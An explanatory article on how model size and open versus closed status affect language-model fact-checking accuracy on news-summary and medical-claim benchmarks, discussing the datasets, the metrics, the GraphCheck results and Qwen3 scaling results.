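# Model size and fact-checking accuracy in open and closed language models, on summaries and medical claims

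## What a fact-checking model does and how its accuracy is measured

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models write fluent summaries and answers, but some of what they write is false or unsupported by their source. People rarely have time to check every sentence against its source, so developers use a second model, called a fact-checker, to do it. The fact-checker can be another language model, which is given the text and an instruction, or a smaller classifier trained only for this task. It outputs a verdict on whether a claim is correct or supported.

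Fact-checking models vary widely in size, which is usually measured by parameter count, the number of learned weights, in billions (B). Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, have public parameter counts, and anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is available only through its maker's service, and the maker usually keeps the size secret. Larger models cost more to run, and one answer can contain dozens of claims to check, so it matters how much more accurate they are. The measured difference depends on which claims are tested, how the test is scored and how size is defined.

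### A document, a claim and a label

Most of the research uses a narrow version of the task called grounded checking, which means deciding whether a given document supports a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper that gave its name to a family of small fact-checkers, defines the task formally. Each test item is a triple (D, c, y), where D is a document, c is a claim, and y is a label that is 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The fact-checker is a function M(D, c) that outputs 0 or 1. If a claim has several documents, support from any one of them is enough. The label 0 covers both documents that contradict the claim and documents that neither support nor contradict it.

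One example in the paper comes from a broadcast interview about airline delays. A speaker named Lin says some airlines will blame the weather and labor problems. Another, Trippler, accepts the weather as an excuse but not labor. In a model's summary of the exchange, some airlines consider both factors beyond their control and experts disagree. That sentence contains four separate facts, and the interview supports three of them. The fourth, that experts reject the weather excuse, is not supported, because Trippler accepts that excuse. One unsupported fact makes the whole claim unsupported, and the fact-checker has to combine remarks by two speakers to find it.

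Medical items tend to be shorter. *COVID-Fact* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2021) includes an example whose evidence is a single sentence: closed environments plausibly contribute to secondary transmission of COVID-19 and promote superspreading events. The claim that closed environments "facilitate" secondary transmission is labeled supported. When "prevent" replaces "facilitate" and the evidence stays the same, the label changes to refuted.

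The label therefore depends on both the document and the claim. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) show this in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* with the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19. An analysis across 51 countries found no correlation between vitamin D levels and recovery or mortality, and the annotators marked the claim as refuted by that evidence. Another study predicted COVID-19 rates of 21.6% among people likely to be deficient in vitamin D and 12.2% among people with sufficient levels, which supports the same claim.

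### Memory, and a model's own errors

A language model can also judge a claim without a document, using facts it absorbed in training. Researchers call this closed-book use, and it is a different skill from checking a claim against a document. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) reports a case where the two lead to different answers. The claim was that statins increase blood cholesterol, and the evidence field was empty. GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, labeled the claim refuted, and statins do in fact lower cholesterol. But because there was no evidence, the correct label was "not enough information", which a 7B open model that Kumar had trained on the task gave. A test with only two labels would have missed GPT-4o's mistake, because "refuted" and "not enough information" both count as unsupported. Such a test does catch the opposite mistake, which a model may make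 when it remembers that a claim is true and marks it supported even though the document never mentions it. Larger models generally hold more facts, so if a test can be answered from memory, their advantage may come from recall rather than from better reading of the document.

Test designers can measure how much of a dataset a model can solve without the evidence. Sarrouti and colleagues trained a small model, T5, on their health claims twice, once with the evidence and once without it. Its macro F1, a score explained below, was 79.6% with the evidence and 48.7% with the claims alone. The wording of the claims therefore helps the model predict some of the labels, but far from all of them.

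Skill at checking is also separate from a model's tendency to write false things, so a ranking of models by how often they "hallucinate", or invent content, does not measure how well they check facts. In a checking test, every model receives the same documents and claims, nearly all written by people or other systems. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explicitly distinguishes its scores, which measure how well models detect unsupported statements, from other research that tests whether models correctly answer questions about obscure subjects from memory.

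### The test data

LLM-AggreFact is the main collection for grounded checking in general text. It began with ten datasets, and its maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Human annotators labeled every item, with some errors. The claims are mostly sentences written by recent models, including summaries of interviews and council meetings, answers from search engines, and steps in chains of reasoning. One dataset, WiCE, uses sentences from Wikipedia instead. The creators left out two well-known datasets whose errors came from models instructed to make mistakes, because they considered such errors unnatural. Where annotators had used finer grades, the creators relabeled "partially supported" claims as unsupported.

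The test sets in LLM-AggreFact vary widely in content and difficulty. *MiniCheck* reports that the original ten hold about 13,000 claims in total, with average document lengths from 100 to 1,841 words and shares of unsupported claims from 10% to 77%. GPT-4 scored 87.8% balanced accuracy on the reasoning steps in REVEAL but 59.2% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from specialists in 32 fields. This 29-point gap for one model is larger than most differences between models, so an average over LLM-AggreFact is hard to interpret without knowing which sets it includes.

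LLM-AggreFact's two news sets come from Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), who pooled nine existing collections of annotated news summaries under the name AggreFact in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. They suspected that progress in error detection came mostly from catching the crude mistakes of old systems, so they sorted the summaries by the system that wrote them. LLM-AggreFact keeps only the newest group, summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5. These were strong summarizers around 2020, but they are now several generations old and far weaker than today's language models.

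AggreFact-CNN summaries average 58 words and stay close to the article's wording, so an error may be only a small deviation from it. AggreFact-XSum summaries average 25 words, rephrase more freely and contain many more errors. Tang and colleagues found that every detection method they tested needed a higher average cutoff score on CNN than on XSum, and concluded that using a single cutoff for both was a difficult compromise.

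*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings for the summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Experts and crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including consistency with the article. One article described a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed him. One system's summary described the incident as "caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4. SummEval is one of the nine collections in AggreFact, so results on SummEval and AggreFact-CNN are probably not independent.

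Using such ratings in a yes/no test requires a cutoff. *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on four general and three medical datasets, and counted a SummEval item as supported only if it scored 5. The paper describes splitting the summaries into individual claims, but its 1,600 items of 63 words each match the number of summaries that 16 systems would produce for 100 articles, which suggests that each "claim" is a whole summary.

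SciFact, one of the medical sets, comes from *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Annotators took sentences in which one biomedical article cites another and rewrote them as short claims, without looking at the cited abstract. An expert then negated some of the claims to produce false ones. Other annotators compared each claim with the cited abstract and chose "supports", "refutes" or "no information". Chen and colleagues use the 809 training claims and count both the 173 refuted claims and the 304 without information as unsupported.

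COVID-Fact starts from 1,296 true claims, all titles of posts in a moderated Reddit forum that requires a scientific or official source. A program created its 2,790 false claims by picking out an important word in a true claim, replacing it with alternatives generated by a language model, and keeping the versions that another model scored as contradictions. For example, it changed "triggers immune response" to "inhibits immune response".

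PubHealth's labels are about whether a claim is true, which is slightly different from whether a given document supports it. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, gathered 11,832 claims from fact-checking and news websites, with the journalists' explanations, and reduced 141 different verdicts to "true", "false", "mixture" and "unproven". They also labeled all 4,103 headlines from Associated Press and Reuters true without checking them, because of the outlets' reputation. Those headlines make up two thirds of the true claims. In Chen and colleagues' version, the accompanying documents average only 77 words, so they are presumably the explanations and not the full articles. Such an explanation can give away the verdict, for example by stating that a supposed Harvard study does not exist.

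HealthVer, a dataset by Sarrouti and colleagues, contains claims that people really made. The annotators took 1,855 claims from web search results for 80 questions about COVID-19 and paired them with passages from scientific abstracts, which gave 14,330 pairs. HealthVer and LLM-AggreFact have conflicting rules for claims with several parts. If the evidence supports one part and doesn't address the rest, HealthVer uses the label "supports", while LLM-AggreFact counts the claim as unsupported.

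The table below gives Chen and colleagues' figures for the seven datasets they used and Sarrouti and colleagues' figures for HealthVer, with "refutes" and "neutral" combined as unsupported.

| Dataset | Origin of the claims | Pairs | Average document length (words) | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5 | 558 | 500 | 10.2% |
| AggreFact-XSum | Summaries by the same kinds of system | 558 | 324 | 48.9% |
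| SummEval | Summaries by 16 systems | 1,600 | 359 | 18.4% |
| ExpertQA | Answers by six systems to specialists' questions | 3,702 | 432 | 19.8% |
| SciFact | Rewritten citation sentences and negations by hand | 809 | 249 | 58.9% |
| COVID-Fact | Reddit titles and machine-made opposites | 4,086 | 72 | 68.3% |
| PubHealth | Fact-checking and news websites | 1,231 | 77 | 51.3% |
| HealthVer | Web search results | 14,330 | 38 | 65.2% |

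The two halves of this table differ in more than subject matter. The medical documents are shorter, three of them by a wide margin, and most of the medical claims are unsupported. Many of the false claims in SciFact and nearly all of those in COVID-Fact are also deliberate alterations of true ones, a kind of error that LLM-AggreFact excludes. If a model does better on medical claims than on summaries, these differences may be the reason.

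### Balanced accuracy and macro F1

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when one label is rare. About 10% of the claims in AggreFact-CNN are unsupported, so a program that always answers "supported" would score about 90% there without catching any errors.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by scoring the two groups separately and averaging. Let TP be the number of supported claims that the fact-checker labels supported and FN the number of supported claims it labels unsupported. Let TN be the number of unsupported claims it labels unsupported and FP the number of unsupported claims it lets through. Then

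$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The program that always answers "supported" gets 90/90 for the first fraction and 0/10 for the second, so its score is 50%. Guessing at random also gives 50% on average, whatever the mix of labels.

A fact-checker that catches 6 of the 10 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 supported ones has a plain accuracy of 78%, well below the 90% that a program would get by labeling every claim supported. Its balanced accuracy is 70%. Balanced accuracy is the fairer measure, but it doesn't show that 18 of the 24 alarms are false, which a user would notice at once.

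Studies that keep three labels, among them those of Sarrouti and colleagues and Kumar, report macro F1. It rests on two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of a fact-checker's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that receive it. For the label "unsupported", recall is the share of real errors caught, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. With P and R for precision and recall, and K for the number of labels,

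$$F1_k = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F1_k$$

The fact-checker with the 18 false alarms has an F1 of 86.7% on supported claims and 35.3% on unsupported ones, which average to a macro F1 of 61.0%. The program that always answers "supported" has a macro F1 of 47.4%. The fact-checker's verdicts thus give a balanced accuracy of 70% but a macro F1 of 61%, and with three labels a guesser's score drops to around a third. A macro F1 from one paper should therefore not be ranked against a balanced accuracy from another.

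Even two balanced accuracies may be calculated under different rules. A prompted language model usually answers yes or no, but a classifier produces a score, which needs a cutoff above which a claim counts as supported. *MiniCheck* uses the midpoint of the scale for every dataset. Tuning the cutoff separately on each dataset instead raised an older classifier, SummaC-CV, from 62.1% to 71.3%, but raised the paper's own best model only from 74.7% to 75.1%. The nine-point gain is as much as one might hope to get from a much larger model. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard does not use tuned cutoffs. Its average over the original ten datasets gives each dataset equal weight, so the 358 claims in WiCE count as much as the 3,702 in ExpertQA.

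### What it means for accuracy to scale with size

People use "scaling" loosely for any tendency of bigger models to do better. A more exact meaning is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in parameter count within a size series, that is, among models of one family and generation that differ mainly in parameter count. If a model with N₁ parameters scores A₁ and its larger sibling with N₂ parameters scores A₂, the gain is

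$$g = \frac{A_2-A_1}{\log_{10}(N_2/N_1)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an 8B model scores 66% and the 32B model of the same series scores 70%. The size ratio is 4, and its base-10 logarithm is about 0.6, so dividing the 4-point gain by 0.6 gives about 6.6 points per tenfold increase in size. This makes size increases of different ratios comparable, but the gain per tenfold increase is still not constant, because scores cannot pass 100% and wrong labels lower the practical ceiling further. A small model that fails to follow the instruction scores near 50%, and a large gain from there may reflect better adherence to the answer format more than better checking.

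The calculation attributes the whole difference in accuracy to size, so the models must be the same in every other respect, especially training. *MiniCheck* compared two classifiers built on the same 770-million-parameter model. The one trained on general entailment data averaged 61.4%, while the one trained on purpose-made examples averaged 74.7%. An 11-billion-parameter classifier, over ten times as large, averaged 61.0%.

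Differences in model generation can also distort size comparisons. Chen and colleagues list Llama 3 8B beside Llama 3.3 70B, but Meta released the larger model months later and had changed its training in the meantime. Any difference between them therefore reflects both size and newer training. The same study's Qwen2.5 7B and 72B allow a fairer comparison because they belong to the same generation. LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard page notes that "more recent and larger-scale models typically perform better", but a leaderboard cannot separate the effects of recency and size.

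For some open models, "parameter count" can mean two things. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and these active parameters determine most of its running cost. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671B parameters in total but only about 37B active ones. It is nearly ten times as large as an ordinary 70B model by total parameters but about half as large by active parameters, since the ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. The active count is the better guide to how much computation each check takes, but the model's memory needs depend more on the total.

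Closed models cannot be reliably compared by size. Chen and colleagues put GPT-4, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a class of models with more than 300B parameters, but the makers have not published the sizes. Closed models' scores can still serve as a target for open models. Researchers can test whether a 70B open model comes within a given number of points of GPT-4o, but any claim that it does so with a tenth of the parameters relies on a guess about GPT-4o's size.

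## Open and closed models compared on four general and three medical datasets

Chen and colleagues ran nine general-purpose language models on their seven datasets. Four are open models with 7B to 72B parameters, one is the much larger open model DeepSeek-V3, and four are closed. Each model received a document and a claim in one prompt, without worked examples, and had to say whether the document supports the claim. The nine models were baselines for GraphCheck, the new method the study is named after. Researchers usually put less work into baselines than into their own method, so these scores need checking against other measurements.

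The paper first appeared in February 2025, and Chen and colleagues presented it at a computational linguistics conference that July. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how the best open and closed models compare today. The paper does test the same models on both summaries and medical claims, using balanced accuracy for both.

| Model | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-XSum | SummEval | ExpertQA | SciFact | COVID-Fact | PubHealth | Overall |
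|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed* | | | | | | | | |
| GPT-4 | 60.7 | 75.4 | 69.7 | 59.6 | 83.3 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 58.3 | 83.2 | 62.6 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| o1 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 70.5 | 58.8 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 72.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.8 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 58.8 | 87.2 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| *Open* | | | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 63.2 | 74.6 | 68.3 | 58.5 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
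| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 85.7 | 69.0 | 76.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.9 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 54.1 | 85.6 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 70.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 | 53.2 | 58.5 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 54.7 |

### Gains from size

The fairer of the two size comparisons is between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. The larger model scores 32.1 points higher on SciFact, 17.6 higher on PubHealth and 10.7 higher on COVID-Fact. On the summary sets, it scores 4.6 points higher on AggreFact-CNN and 2.4 higher on AggreFact-XSum, but its SummEval score is lower, at 53.4 compared with 58.5. Because the size ratio is almost exactly ten, these differences are also the changes per tenfold increase in size. They average a gain of about 20 points on the three medical sets and 0.6 points on the three summary sets.

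The larger Llama model also improves more on medical claims than on summaries, though the contrast is smaller than for Qwen2.5. Scores rise from 62.2 to 85.7 on SciFact but only from 51.3 to 53.5 on AggreFact-CNN. The average gain is 13.5 points on medical claims and 4.9 on summaries. Some of each gain may come from Llama 3.3's newer training, but that can't explain the contrast between summaries and medical claims, since it also appears in Qwen2.5.

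Scores differ little on ExpertQA, the fourth general dataset. The five largest models score between 58.3 and 59.6, and the other four between 51.3 and 54.3.

The figures suggest that size matters a great deal for medical claims and hardly at all for summaries, but the smaller models' summary scores are so low that the differences between them are hard to interpret. On AggreFact-CNN, Qwen2.5 72B scores 49.9, the same as guessing, and the 7B model scores 45.3, which is worse. The set has only about 57 unsupported summaries, so a handful of verdicts can move the score by several points. The 72B model scores 85.6 on SciFact, so it can evidently compare a claim with a 249-word scientific abstract, and it can probably do something useful with a 500-word news article too.

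### The distance from the closed models

Llama 3.3 70B is 8.3 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on overall average. The results are very different when the three summary sets and the three medical sets are averaged separately and ExpertQA is left out.

| Model | Three summary sets | Three medical sets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 70.9 |
| o1 | 70.2 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 68.7 | 79.3 |
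| GPT-4 | 68.6 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.1 | 63.7 |

On summaries, Llama 3.3 70B trails Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 16.9 points and Qwen2.5 72B trails it by 21.0. On medical claims, both open models trail Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about one point and beat GPT-4o by more than six. Both also beat all four closed models on PubHealth.

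The open models' lead over GPT-4o on the medical datasets may come from a prompt that happened to suit GPT-4o badly. GPT-4o scores 62.6 on COVID-Fact, 11 points below the older GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues remark on how poorly it does on the short medical texts. They also tried GPT-4o with GraphRAG, which stores a text as a graph of extracted facts and looks up the relevant ones before answering. GPT-4o then reached 72.7 on COVID-Fact and 74.2 on PubHealth, and its medical average rose from 70.9 to 78.4, higher than either 70B-class model, although its average on summaries fell from 73.2 to 66.2. Its medical score evidently depends a good deal on how the question is presented.

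Although DeepSeek-V3 is open, it matches GPT-4 on summaries and comes within about a point of o1 on medical claims. It has only about half as many active parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but scores 11.6 points higher on summaries. Its much larger total size or better training could explain the gap. The Llama score could also be too low, which can be tested directly.

### A second measurement of Llama 3.3 70B

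AggreFact-CNN, AggreFact-XSum and ExpertQA are also part of LLM-AggreFact, whose public leaderboard includes both Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) lists the scores for each dataset as baselines for its own method. The table below shows them alongside those from the GraphCheck study. The GraphCheck study tested REVEAL, a dataset with short documents, in an extra experiment that did not include GPT-4o.

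| Dataset | Llama 3.3 70B, GraphCheck study | Llama 3.3 70B, leaderboard | GPT-4o, GraphCheck study | GPT-4o, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 53.5 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 68.1 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 60.1 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| ExpertQA | 54.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| REVEAL | 86.8 | 85.5 | – | 86.5 |

GPT-4o's scores in the GraphCheck study and on the leaderboard differ by at most 1.3 points, but Llama 3.3 70B's differ by 15.2 points on AggreFact-CNN and 14.6 on AggreFact-XSum. As a result, the gap between the open model, Llama, and the closed model, GPT-4o, depends heavily on the source. Averaged over these two news datasets, Llama trails by 14.8 points in the GraphCheck study and by less than one point on the leaderboard.

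The leaderboard's figure is more believable. It fits the scores of other open models. Ye and colleagues report that Qwen3 30B, a newer open model, averages 74.7 on LLM-AggreFact with a bare prompt, against 74.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. If the GraphCheck figure were right, a model that is nearly as good as GPT-4o on REVEAL and better than GPT-4o on SciFact would be close to guessing on news. LLM-AggreFact does not include SummEval, so there is no second measurement for it, but the low score there probably has the same cause.

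### What could have lowered the score

Different test items are unlikely to be the cause. On all four datasets in the table, Chen and colleagues' scores for MiniCheck, the small classifier, match to the first decimal those that Ye and colleagues list for its RoBERTa version. Chen and colleagues either ran MiniCheck on the same items or copied the leaderboard's scores, believing the items were the same. The near-identical GPT-4o scores are further evidence that the items were the same.

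The wording of the prompt is a more plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues gave the plain models a longer prompt than they gave their own method. It begins with an instruction to answer in one word, "support" or "unsupport", but the instruction after the document and the claim is to write a line reading "Final Result: 1" or "Final Result: 0". They explain that plain models needed the extra instructions to keep the output format stable, so they had evidently seen answers in the wrong format. A program that looks for "Final Result: 1" could misread an answer of "support", and enough misread answers would pull the score toward 50%. But the models handled this prompt on SciFact and REVEAL, and GPT-4o handled it on every dataset, assuming that it received the same one.

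Ye and colleagues give some idea of how much a prompt usually matters. Their method splits a claim into single facts and takes the model through four questions about each one. When they removed both steps and asked only for a verdict, the average on LLM-AggreFact fell from 76.3 to 74.7 for a 30B model and from 75.6 to 72.1 for a 4B model. A 15-point effect from wording alone would be several times larger than these drops, and would more likely come from unreadable answers than from worse judgment.

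Another possible explanation is the input limit, which Chen and colleagues list as 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. That would cut off the end of some CNN articles, and a model will label a supported claim unsupported if the supporting passage is missing from its input. However, AggreFact-XSum articles average only 324 words, so most would fit, and the loss there is just as large. GraphCheck also runs on Llama 3.3 70B with these settings and scores 72.9 on AggreFact-XSum.

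The settings also limit the answer to five or eight tokens, so a model that starts with a phrase such as "Based on the document" would be cut off before giving a verdict. Long news articles might prompt such openings more often than short abstracts do, but nothing in the study confirms this. The settings may also apply only to GraphCheck and not to the plain models.

Chen and colleagues also ran Llama 3.3 70B with ACUEval, an existing method that divides a claim into separate facts and uses its own prompts. It scored only 55.5 on AggreFact-XSum, 50.0 on AggreFact-CNN and 53.7 on SummEval. Qwen2.5 72B, an unrelated model, is equally weak on all three, but DeepSeek-V3 is not. DeepSeek-V3 was too large for the researchers' four 80-gigabyte graphics processors, so they almost certainly reached it through an online service, like the closed models. The low scores therefore come from the large models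 that they ran on their own machines, and only on the longer general texts. A fault in how those runs handled long inputs or read the answers is a more likely cause than a lack of skill in the models.

The fault remains unexplained. Chen and colleagues report only balanced accuracy, which is close to 50% both for a model that gives nearly every claim the same label and for one that labels claims at random. The share of claims that each model labeled unsupported would help distinguish between these two problems.

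The setup may also have distorted the gains from size. If it lowered the scores of the 70B-class models on summaries, it may have lowered those of the 7B and 8B models too, and then the 0.6-point gain for Qwen2.5 doesn't measure the effect of size. On medical claims, the setup could instead have exaggerated the gain. Qwen2.5 7B scores 53.5 on SciFact, close to guessing, and Chen and colleagues found that their method improved the small models markedly on that dataset but added little to the large ones. Part of the 32-point gain may come from the 7B model's failure to handle the prompt, in which case a better prompt would shrink the gain.

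### Adding a graph of extracted facts

GraphCheck gives the model a graph version of the document and the claim alongside the text. A language model first extracts facts from both as triples of two entities and a relation. In the paper's example, the document describes paracetamol as safe in recommended doses and harmful to the liver in large ones. It yields the triple "Paracetamol, is safe in, recommended doses", while the claim that paracetamol is safe in any amount yields "Paracetamol, is safe in, any amount", which makes the mismatch easy to see.

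The entities become the nodes of a graph and the relations become its edges, each represented by a list of numbers, or vector. A graph neural network, a small network that works on such structures, then updates every node using its neighbors. If v is the vector of node i at layer l, N is the set of its neighbors and e is the vector of the edge from node j to node i, the update is

$$v_i^{(l+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\left(v_i^{(l)},\ \sum_{j\in N_i}\text{MESSAGE}\left(v_j^{(l)}, e_{ji}\right)\right)$$

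where UPDATE and MESSAGE are functions that the network learns. After a few layers each node carries information about facts several steps away. The network adds the node vectors together to get one vector for the document and one for the claim, and a further learned step converts them into a form that the language model can take as input beside the ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues trained only these added parts and kept the language model's weights fixed, so any improvement comes from what the model receives. They used 60% of the 14,000 synthetic examples published with MiniCheck for training and the rest for validation and testing.

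The improvement on summaries is large. Llama 3.3 70B improves from 60.1 to 72.9 on AggreFact-XSum, and its average over the three summary sets rises by more than ten points. Qwen2.5 72B gains more, with its average rising from 53.0 to 69.9. On medical claims, Llama gains one point on average and Qwen loses 1.5.

Chen and colleagues also tried writing the triples out as plain text in the prompt, with and without the trained vectors. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

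| Input | AggreFact-XSum | Three summary sets | PubHealth | Three medical sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and claim | 60.1 | 57.1 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| With triples as text | 60.6 | 57.3 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| With trained graph vectors | 72.9 | 67.5 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
| With triples as text and trained vectors | 66.3 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

On summaries, the triples barely help when the model gets them as text, although the network computes its vectors from the same facts, so the gain must come mainly from the training. Chen and colleagues argue that language models handle long documents poorly and that the trained network helps them follow relations across the text. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GraphCheck also raised Llama from 71.0 to 81.2 on the held-out part of the MiniCheck data, where the documents have fewer than 150 words. Those items closely resemble the training examples,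 and the model may simply have learned from the vectors what counts as "supported" and how to answer in one word.

In that case, Llama 3.3 70B already had much of the skill but didn't use it with the plain prompt in this study. The GraphCheck experiments alone can't establish this, because the added network was trained to compare claims with documents on thousands of examples and may contribute part of the verdict. A run with trained vectors but no graph would have separated the two explanations. The leaderboard provides better evidence. There, the same Llama model with a plain prompt and no graph scores 74.7 on AggreFact-XSum and 68.7 on AggreFact-CNN, higher than GraphCheck's 72.9 and 62.4. The model appears able to achieve most of GraphCheck's improvement on news summaries without GraphCheck.

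The size of GraphCheck's gain also depends on which graph network it uses. On AggreFact-XSum, Llama scored 72.9 with a graph attention network and 64.8 with a graph transformer, but the transformer did better on AggreFact-CNN and SummEval. The main results use whichever network scored higher on each dataset, which nobody could know in advance for new text. Using one network throughout would lower the average on summaries from 67.5 to 66.0 or 64.8, still well above the plain model's 57.1 in the same study.

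On PubHealth, however, GraphCheck lowers accuracy, from 76.9 to 73.6 for Llama and from 76.7 to 71.7 for Qwen. Another table in the paper swaps the two GraphCheck scores, but both are still lower than the plain models' scores. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the plain models' already high accuracy, but that explains only why there was little to gain, not why accuracy fell. They also found that accuracy on PubHealth declined gradually as they used more training data. The training examples teach the rule that a document must support every part of a claim, whereas PubHealth's labels are journalists' verdicts on whether a claim is true. A model that applies this rule more strictly could well agree with the journalists less often, even if it reads the documents no worse than before.

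## Checking summaries with models of different sizes

The 70B-class models in the GraphCheck study scored close to guessing on summaries, probably because of how Chen and colleagues ran them. A test of the effect of size needs a prompt that the larger models can clearly handle. Ye and colleagues provide the most detailed such test, running three sizes of Qwen3 on all eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact with a method modeled on how language students answer true/false reading questions.

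### Splitting a claim and testing each fact

The method uses two prompts. One gives a worked example and asks the model to split a claim into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single point. A sentence about a parkway that opened in 2001, after a year of construction and two decades of requests, becomes three facts. The other prompt presents the document with one fact at a time and takes the model through four criteria in order:

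1. The document mentions the subject and the object of the fact.
2. The document explicitly supports the descriptions of the subject and the object.
3. The document explicitly supports the relation between them.
4. Anything still unverified can be inferred from the document.

A fact fails immediately if its subject or object is missing from the document, or if the document contradicts it. If the document doesn't state a detail, the model checks that detail under the fourth criterion. In the paper's example, a document states that ice can change into water and water into vapor, and "vice versa". The fact to check is that vapor can change into ice. The document mentions both substances but never links them directly, so a checker that stopped at the third criterion would reject the fact. Under the fourth, the model can reverse both changes, combine them and accept the fact.

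The model also writes a short rationale for each verdict. Ye and colleagues read the rationales for wrong verdicts and found that the model sometimes applied the last two criteria too strictly, rejecting a fact over a slight difference in wording.

### From 0.6B to 30B parameters

The 30B model is a mixture of experts with about 3B active parameters, so it needs slightly less computation per token than the 4B model but far more memory. The table gives balanced accuracy for the three Qwen3 models with the full method and for GPT-4o with the leaderboard's direct prompt.

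| Dataset | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | Change, 4B to 30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 51.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 | +1.7 | 68.1 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 51.6 | 70.0 | 74.4 | +4.4 | 76.8 |
| MediaSum (interviews) | 55.2 | 73.7 | 70.6 | −3.1 | 71.4 |
| MeetingBank (council meetings) | 55.4 | 79.3 | 81.8 | +2.5 | 79.8 |
| WiCE | 52.1 | 75.4 | 77.0 | +1.6 | 78.5 |
| REVEAL | 70.4 | 88.3 | 88.4 | +0.1 | 86.5 |
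| ClaimVerify | 54.0 | 72.9 | 72.7 | −0.2 | 69.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 61.3 | 75.3 | 79.4 | +4.1 | 77.5 |
| ExpertQA | 52.3 | 59.1 | 60.6 | +1.5 | 59.6 |
| LFQA | 58.2 | 82.4 | 79.0 | −3.4 | 83.6 |
| RAGTruth | 57.6 | 84.0 | 82.6 | −1.4 | 84.3 |
| Average | 56.3 | 75.6 | 76.3 | +0.7 | 75.9 |

Almost all of the gain comes between the 0.6B and 4B models. That step adds 19.3 points, or about 23 per tenfold increase in parameters, while the step from 4B to 30B adds less than one point per tenfold increase. The 0.6B model was released before the other two, so some of the 19.3 points may come from newer training rather than size.

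Ye and colleagues conclude that performance within a model family consistently improves with size. The average scores support this, but the results on individual datasets are mixed. The 30B model is better on seven datasets and worse on four, and its losses on MediaSum and LFQA are larger than most of its gains. Repeated runs of either model vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the average difference of 0.7 points is barely distinguishable from noise.

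On the four datasets that contain only summaries, the 4B model averages 73.5 and the 30B model 74.8. This 1.4-point difference is larger than the one across the whole collection, but still small. GPT-4o averages 74.0 on the same four datasets, and Llama 3.3 70B averages 72.8.

The paper's other benchmark suggests that size has a bigger effect. FacTax-Benchmark contains 1,592 test items, all summaries of news articles or dialogues, divided into nine small sets. The 4B model averages 73.0 on it and the 30B model 78.0. But nearly half of this five-point gain comes from one set, Polytope, where the score rises from 73.5 to 94.1. Without Polytope, the gain is 3.0 points. Polytope scores range from 41 to 100 across the methods in the paper, which suggests that they depend on a handful of items. The news items also come from the same pool as AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum, so the two benchmarks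 probably overlap, and the larger gain isn't independent evidence.

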